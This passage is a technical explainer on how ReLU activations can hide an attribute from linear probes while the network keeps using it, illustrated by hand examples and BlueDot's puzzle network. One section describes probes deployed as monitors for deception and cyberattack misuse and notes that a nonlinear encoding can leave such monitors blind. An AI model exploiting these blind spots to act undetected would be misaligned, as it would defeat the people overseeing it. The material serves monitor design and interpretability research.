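# How activation functions change what linear probes can read in a neural network

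## What a linear probe reads and what a ReLU does to a layer

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each a list of numbers computed from the one before. A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on one of these lists, without changing the network, to test whether a weighted sum and a threshold are enough to identify an attribute of the input, such as whether a sentence mentions a country. Before a layer's weighted sums are passed to the next layer, the network applies an activation function to each one separately. The best-known activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. This can make an attribute unreadable to a linear probe, leave its readability unchanged, or make an attribute readable that no linear probe could read before.

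### Neurons, layers and activation functions

A neuron multiplies each number in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. The result is its pre-activation:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b, or w·h + b for short.

The neuron then applies the activation function to z, and the result is its activation, the number that the next layer receives. A layer is a set of neurons that take their inputs from the same previous layer, and its width is the number of neurons in it. The designer chooses the activation function before training, which sets the weights and biases.

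Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, explains that without activation functions between its layers, a network of any depth would be equivalent to a single affine function. Each layer would compute a weighted sum plus a constant, which is an affine function, and a chain of affine functions is also affine. The table gives the values of the four activation functions relevant here at four pre-activations, with a slope of 0.1 for leaky ReLU. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

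| Function | Formula | z = −2 | z = −0.5 | z = 0.5 | z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Leaky ReLU | z if z > 0, otherwise 0.1z | −0.2 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 2 |
| tanh | (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ) / (eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) | −0.96 | −0.46 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| GELU | z · Φ(z) | −0.05 | −0.15 | 0.35 | 1.95 |

ReLU clips every negative pre-activation to zero, so −2 and −0.5 give the same output, and the difference between them cannot be recovered from that neuron's output. Leaky ReLU and tanh give every pre-activation a different output, so they can be inverted in exact arithmetic, though tanh squeezes large values close together. GELU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, weights an input by its value, whereas ReLU passes or blocks it by its sign. GELU is the only one of the four functions that is not monotone. In the table, its output is higher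 for −2 than for −0.5, and its minimum is about −0.17, near z = −0.75.

The effect of a ReLU depends largely on the bias. Suppose that w·h ranges from −3 to 3 over all the inputs. With a bias of 4, every pre-activation lies between 1 and 7, and the ReLU changes nothing. With a bias of −4, every pre-activation is negative, and the neuron always outputs zero. Only with a bias between −3 and 3 can the ReLU set some pre-activations to zero and leave others unchanged.

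### The probe and its score

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. For a yes/no attribute the probe computes

p = sigmoid(v·h + c),

where h is the list of numbers at the chosen layer, v and c are the probe's own weights and bias, and the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The answer is "yes" when p exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 that is the same as asking whether v·h + c is positive, so the boundary between yes and no is always flat: a point if the layer has one neuron, a line if it has two, a plane if it has three.

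To fit the probe, a researcher runs labelled inputs through the frozen network, records h for each, and adjusts v and c to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log of the probability that the probe gave to the right answer. Alain and Bengio point out that this problem is convex, so the fitting cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. When a linear probe fails, the cause is therefore more likely to be the layer or the training data than an unlucky training run.

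A linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, if the layer has more neurons than there are training examples, so the probe must be scored on inputs it was not trained on. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of right answers, but it means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy of guessing without looking at the layer. If 90% of inputs lack the attribute, always answering "no" is 90% accurate, so a probe with 91% accuracy does only slightly better than chance.

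AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" input scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" input, with ties counting as one half. If two "yes" inputs score 3 and 1 and two "no" inputs score 2 and 0, the "yes" input scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5, however unbalanced the classes are. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) notes that people often ignore the rule for ties because ties are usually rare. Ties can be common in a very narrow ReLU layer, because clipping can give a large share of the inputs exactly the same activation.

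### Readable, present but hidden, or gone

In a simple example, a layer has one neuron, and half of the inputs have the attribute. The activation is 5 for inputs with the attribute and 2 or 8, equally often, for the others. Checking whether the activation is close to 5 recovers the attribute without error. A linear probe cannot do this because it can apply only one threshold. Its cross-entropy is lowest when it ignores the activation (v = 0) and outputs 0.5 for every input. The AUC of the raw activation is also 0.5, because 5 is above 2 but below 8. Yet the rule "yes if above 3.5" classifies three quarters of the inputs correctly. A middling accuracy can therefore come from an attribute that the layer encodes perfectly, but in a form that a linear probe cannot fully read.

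An attribute is linearly readable at a layer if a linear probe predicts it well above chance on new inputs. The layer then holds a linear copy of the attribute. The neuron with values 2, 5 and 8 holds a nonlinear copy, because the attribute is fully present but recovering it takes a nonlinear function, such as distance from a centre. An attribute is lost when inputs with it and inputs without it produce the same activations, so no function of the layer can predict it better than guessing. The loss is partial if only some inputs with the attribute share their activations with inputs without it.

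Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put these cases on a common scale. They fix a family V of permitted readers, for example all linear probes, and define the information that a layer offers to that family as

I_V(layer → attribute) = H_V(attribute) − H_V(attribute | layer).

Each H_V is the lowest average cross-entropy that any function in V can reach when predicting the attribute, without access to the layer in the first term and with access in the second. If V contains every possible function, the formula gives ordinary mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For the neuron above, ordinary mutual information is one bit, the maximum for a balanced yes/no attribute, but the formula gives zero when V contains only linear probes. Both values would be zero if the neuron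 carried no information about the attribute.

A researcher who suspects a nonlinear copy of the attribute can train a nonlinear probe, usually a small network with its own ReLUs. If the probe succeeds, the attribute is present, but this is weaker evidence about the network under study because a powerful enough probe could work out the attribute from the raw input alone.

### How depth can help a probe without adding information

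Later layers see the input only through earlier ones. The data-processing inequality turns this into a limit:

I(attribute; later layer) ≤ I(attribute; earlier layer),

where I is ordinary mutual information. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, note that the layers of a network form the kind of chain to which the inequality applies, and they prove the matching statement for classifiers: no processing step can lower the error of the best possible classifier. An attribute that is gone at one layer is gone at every layer after it.

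The limit does not apply to restricted readers. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the plain text but is useless to a reader without the computing power to break the code. Decryption adds a great deal of usable information, even though it adds none in the ordinary sense. A ReLU layer can do the same on a small scale. Suppose the neuron with activations h = 2, 5 and 8 feeds a layer of two neurons with pre-activations h − 5 and 5 − h. The three cases become the points (−3, 3), (0, 0) and (3, −3), which still lie on a straight line with the "yes" inputs in the middle. ReLU moves them to (0, 3), (0, 0) and (3, 0), which bends the line at the "yes" inputs. The sum of the two activations is now 3, 0 and 3, so a linear probe with the rule "yes if the sum is below 1.5" makes no mistakes. The mutual information is one bit both before and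 after the ReLU.

Alain and Bengio found that linear probes classified images more accurately at deeper layers of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. A probe on the input got 99% of validation images wrong, a probe after the first block 94%, and a probe after the last block 31%. Part of that drop may come from the later probes having more inputs. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel (one of the parallel maps that an image network computes) into a single number, so the first probe had 3 inputs and the last had 2,048. But the number of inputs can't explain why the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six successive blocks that all had 1,024 channels.

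The inequality covers everything that flows forward at a given depth, and in ResNet-50 one layer's activations are only part of that. The network adds the output of each block to a running sum that bypasses the block. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, do the same, and their running sum is called the residual stream. An attribute can therefore be gone from the activations inside one block and still reach the output through the sum.

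### Before or after the activation function

Write W for the table of weights of a whole layer, so that its pre-activations are z = Wh + b. A linear probe on z then computes

v·z + c = (Wᵀv)·h + (v·b + c),

which is a linear probe on the previous layer's activations h with different weights. Whatever is linearly readable from the pre-activations was already linearly readable one step earlier. The step from h to z can lose a linear copy, if the weights happen to cancel the direction in which it lies, but it cannot create one. In a plain stack of layers, any new linear copy has to come from the activation function.

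This holds for the best possible linear probe, but one trained on limited data may behave a little differently. Turgeman and Tirer study a classifier that estimates the average of each of two classes from a sample and assigns new points to the nearer average. They show that a linear projection to fewer dimensions can lower its error at every finite sample size, because it discards noise and keeps the distance between the classes. A small improvement from h to z therefore doesn't contradict the algebra.

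The equivalence no longer holds after the activation function. Each ReLU neuron passes on its weighted sum for some inputs and outputs zero for the rest, so no single set of weights on h reproduces a probe on the activations. Rotating all of a layer's pre-activations together doesn't change what a linear probe can read from them, because the probe's weights can rotate too, but it makes a large difference to the output of a ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful after an activation function but not in the residual stream.

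Researchers attach probes at different places in a network. Gurnee and colleagues read the activations directly after the activation function. Alain and Bengio placed probes before and after it in a small digit-recognition network. In many studies of language models, researchers probe the residual stream. A statement like "the probe failed at layer 12" could therefore refer to any of these places.

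### An attribute that drops out of view and comes back

BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation, built its *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* around this problem. It trained a network to predict eight yes/no attributes of short texts. After one layer, seven of the attributes each lie along a single direction, but the eighth does not. Yet the network predicts all eight with over 95% accuracy, according to *One axis and two features*, a solver's account of the puzzle. How can the network predict an attribute correctly when a linear probe can't read it at that layer?

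The trained part of the network is a stack of layers with no connections that bypass a layer. By the data-processing inequality, if the network outputs an attribute correctly, every layer before the output must still carry information about it. The output is a sigmoid applied to a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, which has the same form as a linear probe, so the attribute must be linearly readable again at that layer. The inequality doesn't explain how a ReLU could turn a linear encoding of the attribute into a nonlinear one, which weights and biases made it do so, or how the following layer reversed the change.

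The answer matters in practice because probes now run in commercial products. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) describes how probes went from being used for analysis to being deployed for tasks such as detecting deception and flagging misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes that now run in the public versions of Gemini. Probes are cheap because the model computes its activations anyway, and the selected probe had a lower error than a language model doing the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The paper also reports that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, so a monitor can fail for reasons unrelated to clipping. But when a probe for a dangerous attribute scores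 at chance, its developer needs to know whether the attribute is gone from that layer. If it is, training a better probe there is wasted effort. If the layer still holds a nonlinear copy, the model may act on the attribute without the monitor detecting it.

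## A four-point example worked by hand

Two neurons and four inputs are enough to show how a ReLU can hide an attribute from a linear probe while leaving it available to the rest of the network. Each input has two attributes: f, which is +1 or −1, and c, which is 0 or 1. The four combinations are equally common, so knowing one attribute doesn't help to predict the other. The layer receives two numbers, c itself and the product f·r, where r is 3 if c = 0 and 1 if c = 1. Neuron 1 has a weight of 1 on f·r and a bias of 4. Neuron 2 has a weight of 1 on c and a bias of −2. Their other weights are zero, so the pre-activations are

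z₁ = 4 + f·r and z₂ = c − 2.

The table gives these pre-activations and the activations h₁ and h₂ that follow from them.

| f | c | z₁ | z₂ | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 7 | −2 | 7 | 0 |
| +1 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 5 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |

Before the ReLU, each attribute needs only one threshold: f is +1 when z₁ is above 4, and c is 1 when z₂ is above −1.5. The ReLU leaves neuron 1 unchanged because all its pre-activations are positive, so the threshold at 4 still works for f. It sets neuron 2 to zero for every input, so a probe for c can use only h₁. No single threshold on h₁ separates the two values of c, because the inputs with c = 1 lie at 3 and 5, between the inputs with c = 0 at 1 and 7.

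The layer still determines c exactly, because h₁ is 1 away from 4 if c = 1 and 3 away if c = 0. This nonlinear copy of c was already in neuron 1 before the ReLU. The ReLU deleted the linear copy in neuron 2 rather than converting it, so only the nonlinear copy remained. *One axis and two features* reports that BlueDot's trained network also has two attributes on one axis, one given by the side of the centre and the other by the distance from it.

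### What logistic regression fits

For a linear probe p = sigmoid(v·h₁ + d) on this layer, v = 0 and d = 0 give p = 0.5 for every input and an average cross-entropy of log 2, or about 0.693. To see whether a small change in v would help, take the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to v, which is the average of (p − c)·h₁ over the four inputs:

¼ · (0.5·7 − 0.5·5 − 0.5·3 + 0.5·1) = 0.

The derivative with respect to d is also zero. Because the problem is convex, a point where both derivatives are zero is the global minimum, so logistic regression fits a slope of exactly zero.

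The terms cancel because the two classes have the same mean, (3 + 5)/2 = (1 + 7)/2 = 4. *LEACE* (2023) proves a general version of this. If the class means are equal, no linear predictor can have a lower loss than the best constant, for any loss that is convex in the prediction. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class mean, so when the means are equal, a linear predictor can do no better than if every input were the same point. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the converse also holds. If the means differ, some linear predictor has a lower loss than the best constant.

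A threshold can still get three of the four inputs right. The rule "c = 1 if h₁ is below 6" is wrong only for the input at 1. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that the best accuracy of any linear rule equals the share of points in the largest subset that a linear rule can separate perfectly. Here that subset has three points, so the best possible accuracy is 75%.

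Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, so logistic regression doesn't choose this rule. The probe p = sigmoid(6 − h₁) has its threshold in the right place, but it assigns a probability of only 0.7% to the correct answer for the input at 1. Its average cross-entropy is 1.42, about twice the constant's 0.693. A gentler slope reduces the loss, but never below the constant's. For the same layer and attribute, a researcher who searches for the most accurate threshold would therefore report 75% accuracy, while one who fits a logistic regression would report 50%.

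The AUC of the fitted probe is exactly 0.5, because it gives every input the same score. The AUC of h₁ is also 0.5, but He and colleagues warn that equal means do not guarantee this. Suppose every input with c = 1 had an activation of 4, and inputs with c = 0 had activations of 1, 5 or 6, equally often. Both means would be 4 and logistic regression would again fit a slope of zero, yet the c = 0 input would have the higher activation in two thirds of the pairs with one input from each class. In real data the sample means are rarely exactly equal, so the fitted slope is small, its sign depends on the sample, and the AUC on new inputs can fall slightly above or below 0.5.

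### How the next layer makes c linear again

The next layer can recover c with a pair of opposite neurons, as in the earlier example with activations of 2, 5 and 8. The pair is now centred on 4:

u₁ = ReLU(h₁ − 4) and u₂ = ReLU(4 − h₁).

For h₁ = 7, 5, 3 and 1, the pair (u₁, u₂) is (3, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 3). The sum u₁ + u₂ is 3, 1, 1 and 3, so c is 1 when the sum is below 2. The difference u₁ − u₂ is 3, 1, −1 and −3, so its sign gives f. Both attributes are linearly readable again, and a network with this layer could output both without error.

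The sum works because it is an absolute value. Any ReLU can be split into a linear half and a symmetric half:

ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2.

Since ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, adding ReLU(−z) cancels the z/2 terms and leaves |z|, which here is the distance of h₁ from 4, while subtracting ReLU(−z) cancels the |z|/2 terms and leaves z.

Biases other than −4 and 4 can also work. The two neurons give a V-shaped function of h₁, and its corner can lie anywhere between 1 and 7 if the outgoing weights are adjusted to match. With the corner at 6, for example, 5·ReLU(h₁ − 6) + ReLU(6 − h₁) is 5, 1, 3 and 5 for the four inputs, and a threshold at 4 separates the classes. If the corner is at 1 or below, or at 7 or above, all four inputs lie on the same straight arm of the V, and a linear probe still cannot read c.

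A single neuron could do the same job with a different activation function. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), describes a variant of ReLU with a slope of −1 for negative inputs, which makes it the absolute value. In a parametric ReLU (PReLU), this slope is learned during training. *PReLU* (Pinto and Tavares, 2024) shows that a single layer with this activation function and three learnable parameters can compute XOR. One solution has weights of 1 and −1 and a slope of −1. The output is then |x₁ − x₂|, which is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 otherwise.

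### How the bias changes the outcome

The bias of 4 keeps all of neuron 1's pre-activations positive. The next table shows the results for other biases when neuron 1 is the only neuron in the layer. The last column gives the ordinary mutual information between c and the activation.

| Bias | f = +1, c = 0 | f = +1, c = 1 | f = −1, c = 1 | f = −1, c = 0 | AUC for f | AUC for c | Information about c |
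|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.5 bits |
| −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.31 bits |
| −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits |

With a bias of 0, the two inputs with f = −1 have pre-activations of −1 and −3, and the ReLU sets both to zero. No later layer can then recover c for these inputs from this neuron. The inputs with f = +1 remain distinct, at 1 and 3.

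As the bias falls from 4 to −2, the AUC for c rises even though the activation loses information about c. With a bias of 4, the input at 1 is on the wrong side of both inputs with c = 1. Clipping turns those wrongly ordered pairs into ties, which count as one half instead of zero. A higher probe score therefore doesn't prove that a layer contains more information. Accuracy doesn't reveal the loss either, because the best threshold gets three of the four inputs right in each of the first four rows. A nonlinear rule could get all four right with a bias of 4 or 2, but no rule could with a bias of 0 or −2.

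Adding a second neuron can prevent the ReLU from destroying part of the information about c. If the new neuron has the opposite weight and the bias stays at 0, the pre-activations are f·r and −f·r. The four inputs, in the order of the table, are then at (3, −3), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−3, 3). These points lie on a straight line with the c = 1 inputs in the middle, so no linear probe can read c from them. The ReLU moves them to (3, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 3), the same points that the next layer produced in the previous section. The sum of the two activations again separates the classes, so a linear probe can now read c.

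The bias also silenced neuron 2 in the original layer. If its pre-activation is c + b, the gap between its activations for c = 0 and c = 1 is 1 when b is 0 or more, 1 + b when b is between −1 and 0, and zero when b is −1 or less. Multiplying the weight and the bias by the same positive number does not reactivate the neuron. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, give the example of a neuron that computes ReLU(αx − 2α). On the inputs −1, 0 and 1 its pre-activations are −3α, −2α and −α, so it outputs zero for every positive α, though it would be active on any input above 2.

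### What other activation functions leave of c

Leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.1 would turn neuron 2's pre-activations of −2 and −1 into −0.2 and −0.1. A threshold at −0.15 then separates the classes without error, so the linear copy of c remains at a tenth of its original size. In exact arithmetic, the smaller size makes no difference to a linear probe unless something adds noise of a fixed size after the activation function or the researcher penalises large probe weights. To use a copy that is ten times smaller, the probe needs a weight ten times larger, which makes a penalty on the squared weight a hundred times larger. Rescaling each neuron's activations to the same spread before fitting avoids this larger penalty.

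With tanh, the two activations would be about −0.96 and −0.76, so the copy shrinks to a fifth of its size. With GELU, they would be about −0.05 and −0.16. The copy survives but is reversed, with c = 1 giving the lower activation, because GELU is not monotone. Of these four activation functions, only ReLU completely removes the linear copy from neuron 2.

### The weights of a neuron with a negative pre-activation

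Neuron 2 has an incoming weight on c, a bias, and outgoing weights to the neurons of the next layer. Suppose one of those neurons has the pre-activation a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + e, where a₂ is the outgoing weight from neuron 2. For an input with z₂ = −1, h₂ is zero, so a₂h₂ is zero whether a₂ is 1 or 1,000.

The incoming weight is different, because a large enough change to it would matter. If neuron 2's weight on c rose from 1 to 3, its pre-activation for c = 1 would be 3 − 2 = 1, and c would be linearly readable from h₂. But networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight according to the effect of a very small change. Write δ for the derivative of the loss with respect to the next neuron's pre-activation. By the chain rule, the gradients that one input contributes are

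- outgoing weight a₂: δ · h₂
- incoming weight on c: δ · a₂ · ReLU′(z₂) · c
- bias of neuron 2: δ · a₂ · ReLU′(z₂)

ReLU′, the slope of the ReLU, is 1 for positive pre-activations and 0 for negative ones. When z₂ is negative, h₂ and ReLU′(z₂) are both zero, so all three gradients are zero. The input then contributes nothing to the gradient descent update of neuron 2's weights, even if a large enough change to them would lower the loss.

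This holds separately for each input. A neuron that computes ReLU(f·r) gets no gradient from the inputs with f = −1 but gets one from those with f = +1. Neuron 2's pre-activation is negative for all four inputs, so it gets no gradient. *Deep Feedforward Networks* recommends starting training with small positive biases, such as 0.1, so that most ReLUs are active for most inputs at first. Leaky ReLU avoids the zero slope. If its slope is 0.1 for negative pre-activations, the incoming weight gets a tenth of the gradient it would get at a positive pre-activation.

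### The boundary before and after the ReLU

A linear probe on the activations has a straight boundary, but the same boundary is bent when drawn in the plane of the pre-activations. In a layer with two ReLU neurons, for example, a probe might have the boundary h₁ + h₂ = 1. Where z₁ and z₂ are both positive, the ReLU changes nothing, and the boundary is the diagonal segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Where z₁ is positive and z₂ is negative, h₂ is zero and the condition becomes z₁ = 1, so the boundary runs straight down from (1, 0). Where z₁ is negative and z₂ is positive, the boundary runs straight left from (0, 1) along z₂ = 1. Where both pre-activations are negative, h₁ + h₂ is zero, so the boundary never enters that quadrant.

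Pan and Srikumar (2016), in *Expressiveness of Rectifier Networks*, express such boundaries as combinations of straight ones. In this case h₁ + h₂ is at least 1 exactly when at least one of three conditions holds:

z₁ ≥ 1, or z₂ ≥ 1, or z₁ + z₂ ≥ 1.

Each non-empty subset of the neurons gives one condition, so n neurons that all have positive outgoing weights give 2ⁿ − 1 conditions, or 1,023 for ten neurons. Pan and Srikumar prove that matching the boundary of some ReLU networks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 threshold neurons in a one-layer network.

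The bends come from how a ReLU layer flattens the plane. *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers* (Vallin, Larsson and Larson, 2023) shows that in layers with as many neurons as inputs, only the region where all pre-activations are positive keeps its full dimension. With two neurons, the quadrants with one negative pre-activation collapse onto the axes, so (2, −1) and (2, −5) both become (2, 0). The all-negative quadrant collapses to a single point, so (−1, −3) and (−4, −0.5) both become (0, 0), and any attribute that differed between them is lost at this layer.

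All four inputs of the original example lie in the quadrant where z₁ is positive and z₂ is negative. In that quadrant, any probe boundary v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + d = 0 reduces to v₁z₁ + d = 0, which is a vertical line. The horizontal line z₂ = −1.5 separates the classes of c. A linear probe could use this line before the ReLU, but no choice of v₁, v₂ and d produces it afterward.

The next layer avoids this limitation because its boundary, u₁ + u₂ = 2, corresponds to two vertical lines in the original plane, z₁ = 2 and z₁ = 6. The inputs with c = 1 lie between them. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026) uses the term "bent hyperplane" for the set of network inputs at which a given neuron's pre-activation is zero. For a neuron in the first layer, this set is flat. For later neurons, it can bend, cross itself or, like the pair of lines here, consist of separate pieces.

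### How a ReLU makes XOR linearly readable

The standard example of a ReLU creating a linear boundary is XOR. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and the correct output is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. *Deep Feedforward Networks* first fits a linear model by least squares. The fitted model has zero weights and outputs 0.5 everywhere. The class means explain this result, as they did for c. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the mean (0.5, 0.5), and so do (0, 0) and (1, 1).

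The chapter then adds a layer of two ReLU neurons. All their incoming weights are 1 and their biases are 0 and −1, so z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1. The outgoing weights are 1 and −2.

| Input | Pre-activations | Activations | h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 |

Only one of the eight pre-activations is negative, so the ReLU changes only that value, from −1 to 0. Before the ReLU, the points lie on the line z₂ = z₁ − 1, with the XOR-true inputs between the XOR-false ones. The ReLU moves the endpoint (0, −1) off this line to (0, 0), and the boundary h₁ − 2h₂ = 0.5 then separates the classes.

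*Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) describes the solution as two steps. The weights first merge the two XOR-true inputs into one point, and the activation function then moves the resulting three points so that they no longer lie on a line. The merging is harmless for XOR because both inputs have the same answer, but it removes the information about which of x₁ and x₂ was 1. Whether the ReLU has a useful effect again depends on the bias. If neuron 2 had a bias of 0, no pre-activation would be negative and the points would stay on a line. With a bias of −2 or less, neuron 2 would output zero for every input. Any bias between −2 and 0 works with suitable outgoing weights.

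Training can produce this solution, but it more often produces one that computes an absolute value. Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with two ReLU neurons on XOR, using −1 and +1 as input values, and 296 reached a loss very close to zero. These fell into six types. In the two most common, with 88 and 83 networks, the neurons have opposite weights and no bias, so their activations add up to the absolute value of a single weighted sum of x₁ and x₂. Another type, with 34 networks, matches the textbook solution after adjusting for the different input values.

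## How a ReLU removed one attribute from a probe's view in the BlueDot puzzle

In BlueDot's puzzle network, a linear probe can read an attribute, then can't, then can again, much as with c in the four-point example, but the layer has 64 neurons instead of two, and its weights came from training. BlueDot released the trained network in 2026 and set three tasks: find the attribute that has no single direction at one layer, explain how the network represents it there, and train another network with an even stranger representation. About 150 people submitted correct answers. Several published measurements of the layers before and after the one in question, and of the step in between at which the attribute disappears.

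### The network and its eight attributes

The first part of the network is MiniLM, a small transformer that turns each word or word fragment of a text into a list of numbers. Averaging these lists gives one list of 384 numbers for the whole text. BlueDot froze MiniLM's weights and trained only the five layers on top of it. Each of the first four layers ends in a ReLU. The fifth has eight neurons, and a sigmoid turns each neuron's pre-activation into the probability of one attribute.

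Six of the eight attributes concern what the text mentions: a number, a colour, a food, a country, a person or a part of the body. The other two are whether the text is a question and what its sentiment is. A text can have several attributes at once. For example, "Did Maria paint the kitchen blue?" is a question that mentions a person and a colour, so three of the outputs should be "yes".

BlueDot asks about the third hidden layer, counting from one, which has 64 neurons and is the output of the third ReLU. Some published solutions count from zero and call it hidden layer 2, while another places it after the second layer's ReLU.

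A linear probe there can't read whether the text mentions a country. In one solver's sample of 1,500 texts, 746 mention a country, so always answering "no" would be right about half the time. The sample is split almost equally among texts that mention both a country and a food, only a country, only a food, and neither, so knowing whether a text mentions food doesn't help predict whether it mentions a country.

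A probe could also fail because of the labels. If "country" were the XOR of "food" and "person", for example, a linear probe could not read it from clean linear directions for those two alone. The same solver tested all 21 pairs of the other seven attributes, combining each pair with XOR, AND and OR. The best of the 63 combinations matched the country label for 51.2% of texts, about what chance would give. So country is a separate attribute, and the cause of the probe's failure has to lie in the activations.

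### The probe results from layer to layer

The table shows probe results for the country attribute at successive points in the network. Two solvers produced these figures with their own probes, so a difference of a percentage point between rows means little.

| Where the probe reads | Accuracy for country |
|---|---|
| Second hidden layer, activations | 99% |
| Third hidden layer, pre-activations of 53 neurons | 98.1% |
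| Third hidden layer, pre-activations of the other 11 neurons | 47.6% |
| Third hidden layer, activations of all 64 neurons | 43% and 44.5% |
| Fourth hidden layer, activations | 96% |
| The network's own output | 96.4% |

At the third hidden layer, linear probes for the other seven attributes all score about 97% or more. Only the probe accuracy for country falls, and it does so between the pre-activations and activations of a single layer.

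The information is still there after the ReLU. A small nonlinear probe on the same 64 activations classifies about 96% of texts correctly. Another solver measured an AUC of 0.487 for the linear probe and 0.987 for the nonlinear one. For the other seven attributes, the linear AUC was already at least 0.995, and the nonlinear probe did not improve on it.

### Why a probe can score below chance

An accuracy of 43% looks odd for a yes/no attribute that half the texts have, because guessing would give 50%. An unlucky choice of test texts is unlikely to explain the gap. With 1,500 test texts, the accuracy of guessing has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, so 43% is more than five standard errors below 50%. An unlucky random start isn't the cause either, because the solver who reported 44.5% averaged ten probes trained from different starts.

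One possible reason is that logistic regression depends on the class means when these are close together, while accuracy depends on how many inputs fall on the correct side of the threshold. Suppose three inputs with an attribute have activations of 3, 3 and 6.3, and three without it have activations of 2, 5 and 5. The means are 4.1 and 4. Because the mean is slightly higher for inputs with the attribute, logistic regression fits a very small positive slope, with its threshold near the overall mean of 4.05. The probe then predicts "yes" for activations above 4.05, which is right only for the inputs at 6.3 and 2. Its accuracy is 33%, even on the data used to fit it. Yet the AUC is 0.56, because if each input with the attribute is paired with each input without it, the one with the attribute has the higher activation in five of the nine pairs.

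A second possible reason is the split between training and test data. If the two class means are equal over the whole dataset, and country texts happen to have a slightly higher mean in the training data, they must have a slightly lower mean in the test data. The probe's slope then points the wrong way on the test texts. This effect would lower the AUC as well as the accuracy. The measured AUC of 0.487 is within one standard error of 0.5 for a sample of 1,500. This suggests that the first effect matters more here, although different solvers measured the accuracy and the AUC.

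A score reliably below chance contains a little information, because reversing every answer of the 43% probe would give 57% accuracy. That is still far below the network's 96%.

### The 53 neurons that the ReLU sets to zero

A prizewinning solver found where the linear signal for country is lost by attaching probes before and after the third ReLU. Country is still linearly readable before the ReLU, where nearly all of the linear signal is in 53 neurons whose pre-activations are negative for almost every sentence. A linear probe on those 53 neurons alone is right 98.1% of the time, while one on the remaining 11 does no better than guessing.

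After the ReLU, a probe receives 53 numbers that are almost always zero and 11 from which no linear probe could read country even before the ReLU. The 53 neurons correspond to neuron 2 of the four-point example, and the 11 to neuron 1. As in that example, the nonlinear copy was already present before the ReLU. The solver found that a rule based on distance from a centre classified 93.1% of texts correctly before the ReLU and 94.8% after it, so the ReLU removed the linear copy and left the nonlinear one almost unchanged.

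"Almost every sentence" allows for exceptions, which could add up across 53 neurons. If each neuron were positive for 1% of texts, and never two for the same text, 53% of texts would activate one of them. But a probe on all 64 activations receives those exceptions too, and it still scores below chance. What passes through the ReLU in these cases is too little, or too irregular, for a linear probe to use.

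The linear copy of country in the 53 neurons is unsurprising, because the second layer's activations contain a strong one and 53 different weighted sums would normally keep most of it. The other 11 neurons are unusual because they take their inputs from the same layer but contain almost no linear trace of country. The 53 are nearly always zero after the ReLU, so a linear probe reads the other seven attributes mainly from these 11. If even one of the 11 had carried a strong linear signal for country, silencing the 53 would not have hidden it.

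### What the weights and biases have to do

The probe results put fairly tight limits on the third layer's weights. The description below is inferred from those results and the algebra of a layer, not from measuring the weights.

Let Δ be the difference between the second hidden layer's average activations over texts that mention a country and its average activations over texts that don't. Neuron i of the third layer has incoming weights wᵢ and pre-activation zᵢ. Its bias is the same for every text, so subtracting one class average from the other removes it:

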